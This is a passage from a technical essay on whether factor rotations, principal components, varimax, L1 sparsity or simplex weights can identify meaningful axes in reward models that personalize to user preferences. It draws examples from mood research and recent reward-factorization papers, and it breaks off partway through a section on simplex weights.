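Mood research provides a real example of one plane with two sets of named axes. In a typical study, people rate how well words such as "happy", "nervous" and "calm" describe their feelings, and two factors account for much of the variation in their answers.

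In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), James Russell arranged emotion words around a circle with two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sleepy to highly alert). In *Toward a Consensual Structure of Mood* (1985), David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalysed earlier studies and preferred axes rotated about 45 degrees from Russell's. Their axes were positive affect, which is high when people feel enthusiastic and low when they feel sluggish, and negative affect, which is high when people feel nervous and low when they feel calm.

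The table gives idealized positions for five words. The rotation is the same 45-degree one as in the example of Cleo, Dan and Ben.

| Word | Valence and arousal | Positive and negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Enthusiastic | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Nervous | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Calm | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |
| Sad | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

"Happy" and "sad" are exact opposites in both columns, and "enthusiastic" and "nervous" are perpendicular in both, but the names of the axes suggest different theories of emotion. Good and bad feelings are opposite ends of one scale on Russell's axes, while Watson and Tellegen's axes have separate scales for positive and negative affect, so a person can be high on both. At least part of the disagreement was therefore about what to call "positive" and "negative". In 1999 Watson, Tellegen and colleagues renamed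 their axes positive activation and negative activation, which makes it clearer that the high end of each involves arousal.

Watson and Tellegen's side also had evidence that positive affect tends to go with extraversion and negative affect with neuroticism. Their axes therefore line up with personality traits that psychologists measure separately. This is a reasonable argument for preferring those axes, but it could not be made from the mood ratings alone.

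Simple structure is of limited help here. If emotion words are spread evenly around a circle, they are the case Thurstone considered unconvincing. A questionnaire can also create streaks through its choice of words. The 20-word mood scale that Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Tellegen published in 1988 includes "enthusiastic" and "nervous" but not "happy", "sad" or "calm". Its words therefore cluster near the high ends of the positive and negative affect axes, and a search for simple structure will tend to find those axes. The same could happen with preferences if most of the response pairs a developer chose differed in the same way.

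### Triangular loadings

Analysts who only need a unique answer can adopt a convention. Anderson and Rubin distinguish restrictions that limit $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$, which the data could contradict, from restrictions that only choose one of a set of equivalent solutions, which they call "essentially a mathematical convenience".

One such convention makes the first $K$ rows of the loading matrix lower triangular, so the first test loads only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. This requires $K(K-1)/2$ zeros, exactly the number a rotation can always produce. If the first $K$ rows are linearly independent, only one rotation produces these zeros, apart from changes of sign.

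The resulting axes depend on the order of the rows. An analyst can apply the convention to users instead of tests, as in the example of Cleo, Dan and Ben. If Cleo comes first and Ben second, their weights are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the axes are formality and conciseness. If Ben comes first and Cleo second, the axes rotate by 45 degrees, and the weights become (1.41, 0) for Ben and (0.71, −0.71) for Cleo. Listing the users alphabetically would therefore make the first axis the sum of formality and conciseness.

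*Principal Components Estimation and Identification of Static Factors* (Bai and Ng, 2013) sets out three conventions of this kind. One uses principal components, another uses triangular loadings and uncorrelated factors, and the third sets the first $K$ rows of the loading matrix equal to the identity matrix and allows the factors to be correlated. Each imposes $K^2$ restrictions, which is the number of free parameters in a mixing matrix. The conventions make estimates comparable between studies and let statisticians calculate standard errors, but they don't by themselves justify calling a factor "formality".

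### Principal components

Principal components are the most common convention. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. If no two variances are equal, the components are unique apart from their signs. A textbook chapter, *Factor Analysis*, calls the procedure "purely an algebraic undertaking" and says it supports no inferences about the process that produced the data.

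A direction of high variance need not match any single criterion that people judge by. Suppose a set of responses has variance $a$ in formality, variance $b$ in conciseness, and covariance $c$ between the two. If $a > b$, the first component lies at an angle $\theta$ from the formality axis, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a-b}.$$

With variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 0.6, the angle is about 11 degrees. The first component is then roughly 0.98 times formality plus 0.19 times conciseness, so "formality" would be a reasonable label for it.

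The covariance depends on the prompts. In a set of business emails, the more formal responses might also be more concise, while in a set of legal questions they might be longer. The sign of $c$ would then differ, and the first component would tilt in opposite directions for the two sets, though nobody's preferences had changed. If an analyst computes the components from users' weights, they similarly depend on the mix of users.

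The first component also depends on the scale of each criterion. Suppose the developer halves the formality function and doubles everyone's formality weight, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The variances are now 1 and 1 and the covariance is 0.3, so the first component lies at 45 degrees. In the original units it is 0.35 times formality plus 0.71 times conciseness, and the best label is now "conciseness". When two criteria have equal variance, any positive correlation, however weak, puts the first component exactly halfway between them.

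Principal components therefore rule out rotating the factors but still allow stretching them. A developer can avoid this problem by computing the components from the table of predicted reward gaps, which is the same under any mixing matrix. Those components would still depend on which users and pairs the table contained.

They can also be very sensitive to sampling error. Suppose that formality and conciseness are uncorrelated in the population but have a covariance of 0.05 in the sample.

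| Variances | Angle between estimated and true components |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | about 3° |
| 1.05 and 1.00 | about 32° |

The tilt depends on the size of the error relative to the difference between the two variances. An error of 0.05 is typical for 400 independent responses when both variances are near 1. Reducing the typical tilt in the second row to 3 degrees would take around 170,000 responses. If the variances are exactly equal, every direction in the plane is equally good, and more data won't help. The plane can still be stable if both variances are well above those of the remaining components.

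### Labelled components in reward models

Two recent reward models use principal components and describe some of them in terms of human preferences: PReF, a factorization by Shenfeld and colleagues, and Decomposed Reward Models, introduced by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*.

PReF starts training from principal axes. It computes the singular value decomposition of the table of observed choices, keeps the $K$ largest components, and divides each singular value equally between the user weights and the functions. It then trains the network to reproduce these function values. Finally, it adjusts the network and the weights together to maximize the probability of the observed choices, with a penalty on large user weights.

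Replacing this starting point with random user weights made accuracy vary much more across ten training runs with different random seeds, especially for new users. But later training can still rotate or stretch the axes, and the penalty doesn't prevent rotation. The researchers therefore computed new principal components from the trained network's outputs to label the dimensions.

GPT-4 labelled these components based on the responses at the two ends of each. The researchers report recovering "some of the axes" behind the data, including formality and length.

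Their simulated users are a demanding test of whether variance can identify axes. There are seven attributes (length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence), each with two poles, such as verbose and concise. A user has a preference on exactly two attributes, which gives 21 pairs of attributes with four combinations of poles each, or 84 users. If a user's two preferences are equally strong, every attribute has the same variance across the 84 users, and no two attributes are correlated. The users' true weights therefore vary equally in every direction of the seven-dimensional space, and their principal components would be arbitrary.

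Any preferred axes must then come from the responses and the training. A language model wrote the responses to fit the same seven attributes, and it may have varied length, for example, much more than politeness, which would give length a larger variance and a fairly stable component. Attributes with similar variances would tend to blend. With about 200 responses in the data set, sampling error alone would typically tilt components with variances of 1.05 and 1.00 by about 35 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees for variances of 2 and 1. Such blending could explain why only some of the attributes reappeared.

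The labels would probably not reveal such a tilt. If two attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a direction 32 degrees from formality still has a correlation of 0.85 with formality. Responses at one end would be mostly informal and those at the other mostly formal, so "Informal vs. Formal" would be a natural label. That label would omit the other attribute, even though the direction has a correlation of 0.53 with it. The prompt also asks for a single property, which makes GPT-4 less likely to report a mixture. The labels are therefore good evidence that the reward subspace contains directions close to formality and length, but only weak evidence that the components are those attributes.

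Shenfeld and colleagues present the labels as a check that their model has learned something meaningful, but the model's usefulness doesn't depend on them. In the study with 28 volunteers, the system generated many candidate responses and chose the one with the highest predicted reward for the user. It would have chosen the same response in any basis. Its win rate was 67% (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. In a test with simulated PRISM users, personalized responses beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five answers per user. Prompts that the real participants had written to describe what they wanted achieved 62%.

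The variances may also help a developer choose $K$, which affects the subspace rather than the axes within it. On the PRISM data, the singular values levelled off at about six dimensions, and adding more than six functions didn't help much.

### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo and colleagues derive reward functions from preference comparisons without needing to know who made each choice. They use a frozen model that turns a prompt and response into an embedding of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They compute the principal components of these differences and treat each component as a separate reward function, or head. To adapt to a new user or task, they measure how well each head alone predicts a few example choices and give the better heads larger weights.

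They argue for this approach on practical grounds, since it needs only ordinary comparisons, without separate ratings for safety or humour, and no training beyond the principal component analysis. They tested it on two benchmarks, one of which has five named attributes with at least 80 comparisons each. The table gives the accuracy of a single head trained on all the data and of the best of the first 100 components, for two underlying models.

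| Attribute | Gemma: trained head | Gemma: best component | Llama: trained head | Llama: best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 51% | 80% (nos. 9, 26) | 72% | 90% (no. 10) |
| Storytelling | 66% | 83% (no. 12) | 84% | 91% (no. 5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 82% | 89% (no. 12) | 88% | 98% (no. 37) |
| Scientific rigour | 88% | 88% (no. 34) | 94% | 96% (no. 0) |
| Humour | 69% | 96% (no. 9) | 89% | 95% (nos. 7, 37) |

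Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates the result, but not nearly enough to explain these scores. If 100 heads were independent and at chance on 80 comparisons, the best would get about 64% right. So some components do predict choices about particular attributes well.

The components still don't each have a single meaning. With Gemma, component 9 is best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, and component 12 is best for both storytelling and creativity. With Llama, component 37 is best for creativity and tied for best on humour. This may be because the attributes overlap in the benchmark. Even then, a developer who named component 9 "humour" would find that increasing its weight also favoured responses the benchmark counts as user-friendly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head individually and that their method doesn't control what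 each head means.

Calling the components directions of preference is also a problem. Let $z$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings. If an annotator had made the opposite choice, $z$ would become $-z$, but the matrix $zz^\top$, which is used to compute the covariance, would be the same. Reversing every choice in the data set would therefore leave all the components unchanged. The choices can affect the components only through the average of $z$, which standard software subtracts before computing them. So the components mainly describe how the responses in a pair tend to differ, and the preferences enter when the method assigns weights to the heads.

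Luo and colleagues do offer a mathematical link between preference learning and principal components, which they describe as approximate. They assume that $z$ averages zero and look for the vector $w$ that maximizes the likelihood of the choices minus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. For small rewards they replace $1-\sigma(t)$ with $\tfrac12 + ct$, where $c$ is a constant, and conclude that $w$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the differences. But the constant is $-\tfrac14$, which turns their condition into

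$$\Sigma w = -8\lambda w.$$

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$. The argument for these components must therefore depend on the experiments.

The most informative experiment compares the components with random directions. For each attribute, the method used five example choices to weight 100 heads. With Gemma, average accuracy over the five attributes was 71% for the single trained head, 85% for the better of two sets of random heads, and 90% for the principal components. With Llama, the figures were 84%, 88% and 93%. Random heads thus achieved nearly three quarters of the principal components' improvement over the single head for Gemma, and over a third for Llama.

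If the weights in a reward factorization are fitted freely, any two bases of the same subspace perform equally well. Here the basis can affect the predictions because the adaptation rule scores each head separately and gives it a positive weight. The result is good evidence that principal components are useful heads for adapting to a new task from a few examples. However, the random heads also span a different subspace, so the advantage could come from the subspace instead of the axes. Luo and colleagues could separate the two effects by randomly rotating the leading components among themselves and repeating the test. If the rotated heads matched individual attributes just as well, there would be no more reason to give those labels to the original axes than to the rotated ones.

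## When sparse or non-Gaussian factors fix the rotation

No amount of data can distinguish one rotation from another when the factors are Gaussian, but people's weights don't have to be Gaussian. If most people care about only one or two criteria, the distribution of their weights has features that the covariance doesn't capture, and these can reveal the axes.

### Maxwell's theorem

In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that independent variables have a rotationally symmetric distribution only if they are Gaussian. Suppose users' weights on formality and conciseness are independent, each with density $f$, and that their scatterplot looks the same from every angle. The joint density $f(x)f(y)$ can then depend only on the distance from the origin:

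$$\log f(x) + \log f(y) = h(x^2+y^2).$$

So a function of $x^2$ plus a function of $y^2$ must equal a function of their sum. Only linear functions do this, so $\log f(x) = a - cx^2$ and $f$ is a Gaussian density.

With any other distribution, some rotations change the scatterplot. If both weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the scatterplot is a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in both, but in the diamond they are not independent, because a user at the extreme of one coordinate must be at zero on the other.

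Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. A standard result is that if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the mixed signals determine the sources up to order, sign and scale. One Gaussian source is allowed because fixing the other sources' axes also fixes its axis.

ICA usually starts by standardizing the data, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Standardizing user weights removes most of the ambiguity in a reward factorization, because any two bases that fit equally well give the same standardized weights up to a rotation. The second step is to find the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

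### The varimax criterion

The psychologist Henry Kaiser had proposed a rotation of this kind in 1958, well before ICA. His criterion, varimax, chooses the rotation that maximizes

$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N} z_{uk}^4 - \Big(\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N} z_{uk}^2\Big)^2\right],$$

where $z_{uk}$ is user $u$'s weight on axis $k$ after the rotation. The bracket is the variance of the squared weights on one axis, which is large when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. For standardized weights the second term doesn't change with the rotation, so varimax simply maximizes the sum of the fourth powers.

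Rohe and Zeng explain the preference for sparsity with a single point on the unit circle. Since $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$,

$$x_1^4 + x_2^4 = 1 - 2x_1^2x_2^2,$$

which is largest when one coordinate is zero. For a whole population, the users can pull in different directions. Cleo's weights of (1, 0) score 1 on the original axes and 0.5 after a 45-degree rotation. Ben's weights of (1, 1) score 2 on the original axes and 4 after the rotation, which gives him a single large weight. In a population of such users, with positive and negative weights equally common, varimax chooses the formality and conciseness axes only if users with one criterion outnumber users with two by more than four to one.

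The general condition involves kurtosis. Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be a user's true weights, independent and standardized, and let $\kappa_i$ be the kurtosis of $z_i$, which for a standardized variable is the average of $z_i^4$. For a direction $a$ of length 1,

$$E\big[(a\cdot z)^4\big] = \sum_i \kappa_i a_i^4 + 3\sum_{i\neq j}a_i^2a_j^2 = 3 + \sum_i(\kappa_i-3)\,a_i^4.$$

Now add this up over $K$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a rotation $O$:

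$$3K + \sum_i(\kappa_i-3)\sum_j O_{ij}^4.$$

The squared entries in each row of $O$ sum to 1, so the fourth powers of the entries sum to at most 1, with equality only if the row has a single nonzero entry. Therefore, if every weight is leptokurtic ($\kappa_i > 3$), the total is largest when the axes match the true ones, up to order and sign.

If every kurtosis is below 3, the same formula makes the true axes the worst choice. The evenly spread weights have a kurtosis of 1.8, so varimax would score the diamond higher than the square. ICA methods avoid this problem by maximizing a quantity that grows as kurtosis moves away from 3 in either direction, or by using other measures of non-Gaussianity.

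### Two traits out of seven

Suppose there are seven traits, and each user cares about two of them, with a weight of 1 or −1 at random. A given weight is nonzero with probability 2/7, so the averages of its square and its fourth power are both 2/7. Its kurtosis is

$$\frac{2/7}{(2/7)^2} = \frac72 = 3.5,$$

and varimax can work. If users care about three traits each, the kurtosis is 7/3, or about 2.33, which would make the true axes the worst choice if the weights were independent.

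The traits aren't quite independent, because each user holds a fixed number of them, so holding one makes the others less likely. The true axes score best if $\kappa - 3c$ is positive, where $c$ is the average of $z_i^2z_j^2$ for two different traits. If the traits were independent, $c$ would be 1, but it is 7/12 when users hold exactly two traits and 7/9 when they hold three.

| Traits per user | Kurtosis | $\kappa - 3c$ if weights were independent | $\kappa - 3c$ with the number of traits fixed |
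|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | −1.25 | −0.88 |

Fixing the number of traits per user therefore helps varimax when each user holds two. When each user holds exactly three, every rotation gets the same varimax score, and no criterion based on fourth moments can identify the axes.

The two-trait row describes Shenfeld and colleagues' 84 simulated users if each user's two preferences are equally strong. Principal components cannot identify the attributes from these users' true weights, but varimax would recover all seven. This is because a direction scores 3.5 if it matches an attribute and about 2.6 if it lies halfway between two. But in practice a developer has only estimates of the weights.

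If the nonzero weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and a share $p$ of all weights are nonzero, the kurtosis is $3/p$, so any proportion of zeros makes the weights leptokurtic. Equal-sized nonzero weights need more zeros, and a weight that is always 0 or 1 must be zero more than about 79% of the time. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic if it is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero. This bound is fairly tight, given the 79% needed in the 0-or-1 case.

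Real weights are unlikely to be exactly zero. Rohe and Zeng also show that adding a small independent disturbance to a leptokurtic variable leaves it leptokurtic if its kurtosis was high enough. For a kurtosis of 3.5, their condition allows a disturbance of any distribution with up to 8% of the variable's variance.

### Estimating the axes from a data table

The derivation above assumes that the analyst already knows the true weights up to a rotation. Rohe and Zeng's main theorem instead starts from a noisy table with expected value $ZBY^\top$. For preferences, the rows of $Z$ would be the users' weights and the rows of $Y$ the gap vectors of the pairs. The $K \times K$ matrix $B$ allows the natural axes for users to differ from those for pairs.

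Their procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the row and column averages from the table.
2. Compute the $K$ leading principal components and give each the same length.
3. Rotate them with varimax.

The second step works because the components of the noise-free table are the true factors after centring, standardizing and rotating. Principal component analysis chooses its axes using only variances and covariances, but its scores keep the shape of the users' distribution, so a later rotation can use that shape.

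The theorem requires that users be drawn independently from one distribution and that each user's $K$ weights be independent and leptokurtic. It also limits how extreme the factors and the noise can be. Under these conditions, and up to the order and signs of the factors, the largest error for any user shrinks to zero as the numbers of rows and columns grow together.

This guarantee gives little information about the error at any particular sample size. For yes-or-no data in which ones are rare, the bound on the error falls roughly as the number of ones per row to the power −0.24, so halving the bound takes about 18 times as many ones per row. The theorem also requires the number of ones per row to grow faster than $(\log n)^{11.1}$, which is larger than $n$ until $n$ reaches about $10^{18}$. The method may need far less data in practice, but the evidence for that comes from examples and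 simulations.

Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to citations among 22,688 academic journals. With ten factors, it produced recognizable fields such as medicine, economics and mathematics. Three leading statistics journals loaded mainly on the computing and economics factors, while the *Annals of Probability* loaded on mathematics. With 50 factors, all four loaded on a factor for probability and statistics, and with 100 that factor split in two. All three solutions are sensible, and Rohe and Zeng argue that the right number of factors depends on the purpose. For preferences, this means an axis labelled "style" in a small model could split into formality and humour in a larger one, even if varimax works perfectly in both.

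Preference data also need an extra step. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, point out that the procedure does not directly apply when a logistic function turns the factors into probabilities, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They suggest first estimating the table of probabilities, then converting each to a reward gap with the inverse logistic function and continuing as before. A developer who has already fitted a reward factorization could instead standardize the fitted user weights and rotate them.

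The standardization matters. Many analysts multiply each component by the square root of its eigenvalue before rotating, and Rohe and Zeng show that varimax then generally misses the true axes, even when the factors are independent. Shenfeld and colleagues initialize training with a similar scaling.

### The number of users

Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, ask how many observations $n$ (here, users) varimax needs when there is no noise and only the rotation is unknown. If the kurtosis is a fixed number above 3, they find that slightly more than the order of $K^2$ is enough. They also state that varimax fails below this order, although their proof covers only $n$ below about $K^2/(\log n)^2$.

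With too few users, varimax can score higher by pointing axes at individual users than by finding the true axes. A user's standardized weight vector has length about $\sqrt K$, so an axis pointing straight at that user adds about $K^2$ to the sum of fourth powers. Pointing half of the $K$ axes at users adds roughly $K^3$. The true axes have an advantage proportional to $nK$, which is smaller when the number of users $n$ is well below $K^2$.

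For eight functions, $K^2$ is only 64, so it is unlikely to be the main obstacle for preference models. Kurtosis close to 3 is more worrying because the number of users in Han and Zhang's sufficient condition grows as $1/(\kappa-3)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. Reducing the excess kurtosis from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore multiplies that number by 100.

Simulations in Pensky (2023), *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, show the same difficulty with only two factors. The table gives the average error in the estimated factors, relative to their standard deviation, when the data contain no noise.

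| Kurtosis | Error with 100 rows | Error with 500 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Choosing the axes at random would give an error of about 0.39, so at a kurtosis of 3.25 varimax was not much better than guessing. Low kurtosis increased the error more than moderate noise did. With 500 rows, a kurtosis of 9 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the error was 0.17. Pensky used heavy-tailed factors without exact zeros, and sparse weights with the same kurtosis might be easier to recover.

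Noise also makes low kurtosis worse, because estimation errors bring the distribution of the estimated weights closer to Gaussian. Suppose each user in the seven-trait example judges 15 pairs, with typical gaps of size 1 on every trait. Yes-or-no answers contain so little information that an unbiased estimate of one weight has a variance of at least 4/15, or 0.27. The true weights have a variance of only 2/7, or 0.29, so about half the variation in the estimates is noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is multiplied by the square of the true weights' share of the variance, which reduces it to about a quarter of its original value. Under Han and Zhang's condition, a developer might need around 14 times as many users to compensate.

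This assumes that the noise is equally large in every direction. If the pairs differ a lot in length but hardly at all in politeness, the estimated weights on politeness will be much noisier than those on length. Standardizing then adjusts for the combined spread of the noise and the preferences, so the axes can tilt however many users there are.

For real annotators, the share of noise may be far higher than half, since user-specific weights barely changed accuracy when Eldagla and colleagues tested them on Community Alignment. Rotating such weights would mostly fit the axes to estimation errors.

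### High kurtosis without any axes

Varimax returns a set of axes for any data, even a perfectly round cloud, so an analyst needs a way to tell whether the axes mean anything. The obvious check, whether the rotated weights have a kurtosis above 3, can mislead.

Suppose users' weights are Gaussian and equally spread in all directions, but half the users answer three times as consistently as the rest. In the Bradley–Terry model, this multiplies all of their weights by 3. The kurtosis along every direction is then

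$$3\times\frac{(1+81)/2}{\big((1+9)/2\big)^2} = 4.92.$$

The weights are leptokurtic, yet their distribution looks the same under every rotation. Maxwell's theorem doesn't apply because the weights are not independent. A user with a large weight on one axis is also likely to have large weights on the others. Kaiser originally recommended scaling each row to length 1 before rotating, which would remove this effect, but he later dropped the step, and Rohe and Zeng leave it out.

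Outliers can also produce high kurtosis. In an analysis of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, Rohe and Zeng discarded 12 of the first 50 principal components because a few articles dominated them. Preference models are also prone to outliers. If one direction correctly predicts every choice a user has made, the likelihood keeps rising as the user's weight on that direction grows, so without a penalty the weight grows without limit. A user with few answers can easily end up with a very large weight on a direction that mostly reflects chance.

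Thurstone's plots are a better check than the kurtosis alone. Rohe and Zeng argue that by looking for radial streaks, Thurstone was in effect testing whether the factors were non-Gaussian enough to identify the axes. In the example with inconsistent users, the plot would show a round cloud with a dense centre and no streaks. An outlier would appear as an isolated point. Eight functions require only 28 plots, one for each pair of axes.

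### Correlated values

People who value formality may also tend to value politeness. Standardizing the weights removes this correlation, but it also makes the true axes no longer perpendicular. If the true weights have a correlation of 0.5, the streaks are 120 degrees apart after standardizing. Varimax can only produce perpendicular axes, so at best each axis is 15 degrees from its streak. The first estimated weight then has a correlation of 0.97 with formality and 0.26 with politeness. If the true correlation is 0.3, these figures are 0.99 and 0.15.

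Rohe and Zeng report that their method easily handles correlated factors in practice, and note that independence is sufficient for their theorem but may not be necessary. They cite Kaiser, who compared a similar method with a more elaborate one over 40 or 50 studies and found an average correlation of 0.99 between their factors. This shows that the two methods agree, but both could be wrong. Still, the calculation for two weights suggests that moderate correlations do limited harm. A label such as "formality" would remain roughly right, although increasing that weight would also make responses somewhat more polite.

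Centring can also create correlations. If every user belongs to exactly one of several groups, with a nonzero weight only on that group's function, the uncentred columns are already perpendicular, and centring makes them correlated. Rohe and Zeng recommend not centring in this case. Centring is the right choice when the weights are independent with a nonzero average, for example if most people like concise responses. A mixture of the two cases has no simple fix.

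### Rotating to minimize absolute values

A second way to look for sparse axes is to minimize the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For Cleo, Dan and Ben, this sum is 4 on the original axes and 4.24 after the 45-degree rotation, so the L1 criterion selects the original axes, whereas varimax selects the rotated ones. Varimax does so because it raises the weights to the fourth power, which makes Ben's single weight of 1.41 contribute much more than the others.

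In a balanced population of such users, L1 rotation chooses the original axes if users with one criterion outnumber those with two by 1.41 to one, while varimax requires four to one. L1 rotation also works when users have exactly three of seven traits, where varimax gives every rotation the same score. The average absolute weight is then lowest on a true axis, at 0.43, compared with 0.51 halfway between two. With five of seven traits, the average is lower on the halfway axes (0.67) than on the true ones (0.71). Both methods fail if most people care about most things.

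Chen and Xu compared the criteria on simulated data with five factors. The L1 rotation was more accurate when half of the factor values were exactly zero, while varimax was better when none were zero but the distribution had heavy tails. The choice should therefore depend on whether a developer expects users to ignore most criteria or to have a few very strong preferences among many weak ones.

Freyaldenhoven (2020), in *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models*, proves that minimizing the L1 norm can recover the true loadings if they are sparse. The method allows axes at any angle, which is important when values are correlated. In one simulated example, two factors each affect 120 of 207 variables, with 33 affected by both. The principal components show no visible pattern of zeros, but among weighted sums of the two components, the L1 norm has two local minima that closely match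 the true loading vectors.

Freyaldenhoven argues that existing criteria such as varimax lack theoretical justification. Rohe and Zeng's theorem provides one for varimax, assuming independent random factors. Freyaldenhoven instead assumes a pattern of zeros in the loadings and doesn't need the factors to be independent.

The L1 method also includes a test for sparsity, which counts the loadings close to zero in the sparsest rotation and compares that count with the number expected if no true loading were zero and the loadings followed a Gaussian distribution. The test found strong evidence of sparsity in stock returns and US economic indicators. The R package *l1rotation* (Freyaldenhoven and Kobler, 2025) implements the rotation and the test. A developer could run such a test before labelling any axis, since a negative result would suggest that sparsity gives no reason to prefer one rotation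 over another.

Another option is to penalize the absolute values of the loadings during fitting instead of rotating afterwards. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) favours this because rotated maximum-likelihood estimates often have too few zeros. *Sparse Approximate Factor Estimation for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) treats an L1 penalty on the loadings as enough to identify the factors up to order and sign. Such a penalty will usually select one basis, even from a round cloud, where the choice reflects only sampling error. The selected axes are the true ones only if the true loadings are sparse enough. Unlike rotation, penalties also shrink the estimates and so change the predictions.

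### Sparse weights or sparse functions

Freyaldenhoven's result concerns loadings, which correspond to the gap vectors in a reward factorization. Gap vectors are sparse if the two responses in a typical pair differ on only a few criteria, while user weights are sparse if a typical person cares about only a few. Either assumption can hold without the other.

Two responses sampled from a language model often differ in length, tone and content at once, so their gap vector has few zeros. A developer can make the gaps sparse by rewriting each response to change one attribute at a time. But the axes would then reflect how the developer wrote the pairs, just as the axes of mood can reflect the choice of words in a questionnaire.

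Sparse user weights are better evidence about what people value because they come from the people themselves, but they are harder to estimate. Each user may answer only a dozen questions, while thousands of users can judge a single pair.

If both the weights and the gaps meet Rohe and Zeng's conditions, a developer can rotate each separately and estimate the matrix $B$ that connects them. If $B$ is roughly diagonal once the axes are in matching order, that would mean the criteria people care about are also those on which responses differ. This would support the axes more strongly than either rotation alone. If $B$ still has large off-diagonal entries, the developer has two reasonable sets of axes and must decide which to label.

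### When sparsity alone is enough

Fixing the rotation doesn't strictly require independence or high kurtosis. Sparse dictionary learning describes each observation as a combination of a few elements from a learned "dictionary", and researchers have studied when sparsity alone makes those elements unique. In a reward factorization, the elements are the $K$ basis reward functions and the observations are the users.

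If every user has at most two nonzero weights, each user's weight vector lies in a plane spanned by two axes. With eight functions, there are 28 such planes. If every user also has at most two nonzero weights in a second basis, the 28 planes of that basis must contain all the users too. If one of the original planes is not among them, each new plane meets it in at most a line. If no two users in that original plane have proportional weights, each new plane contains at most one of them, so the new planes cover at most 28 of its users. With 29 users in every original plane, or 812 in total, the two sets of planes must therefore be the same. The axes are the lines where the planes intersect, so they are also the same, apart from order, sign and scale.

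The users can be correlated in any way for this argument, but they must combine their two criteria in different proportions. Without that variety, sparsity can fail completely. Suppose there are four traits and each user holds exactly two, with weights of 1 or −1. Apply the rotation

$$R = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A user with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) now has weights (1, 0, 1, 0). Every other user also has exactly two nonzero weights, each 1 or −1, and if all 24 kinds of user are equally common, the distribution of weights is unchanged. Each new function mixes all four traits, but any criterion computed only from the weights, including varimax and the L1 norm, has the same value in both bases.

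Varying the strengths removes the ambiguity. A user with weights (1, 0.5, 0, 0) would have weights (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25) after the rotation, with no zeros. The strengths are therefore as informative as the zeros, and the developer has to estimate both from noisy choices. With a dozen answers from each user, a true weight of 0.25 will often be indistinguishable from zero.

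## What nonnegative weights do and do not fix

Sparsity can fix the axes only if people ignore most criteria. Some developers instead assume that no user has a negative weight on any basis reward function. This rules out some mixing matrices, such as the 45-degree rotation, which gave Cleo a weight of −0.71 on the second function. But many others keep everyone's weights nonnegative and fit the observed choices equally well.

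### Simplex weights

LoRe, the factorization that Bose and colleagues proposed, uses simplex weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Training counts every user equally, however many choices they made. LoRe does not restrict the functions, and the developer can also train some of the language model's earlier layers or a small network on top of the embedding.

Lee and colleagues kept the simplex weights in their 2026 method, Variational Reward Factorization. A network maps some of a user's past choices to a Gaussian distribution. Each of the $K$ basis functions also has a Gaussian, and the user's weight on a function is larger when the two Gaussians are closer. Each basis function's Gaussian starts at a random position, and training moves it to reduce the loss. Lee and colleagues call each basis "a distinct preference style", but nothing in the procedure refers to conciseness or any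 other named style.

We can treat each reward function as a point whose coordinates are its reward gaps on all the pairs. With simplex weights and two basis functions, every user's reward lies on the line segment between them. With three basis functions it lies in a triangle, and with four in a tetrahedron. In general, the shape is a simplex with the basis functions as its corners, and a user's weights describe how close that user's reward is to each corner.

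The sum-to-one rule also limits how strong a user's preferences can be. Ana's weights were (3, 1) and Ben's were (1, 1), so neither pair sums to one. A simplex model with two functions can still fit both users, but its corners must lie on the line through their rewards. Every point on that line has a conciseness weight of 1, so no corner can be pure formality. Adding a third function that is zero everywhere solves this, because a user with weak preferences can put the leftover weight on it.

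### Moving the corners outward

Simplex weights don't provide identifiability if the basis is unrestricted, although Eldagla and colleagues suggest that they do when they write that removing the simplex constraint "costs *identifiability*".

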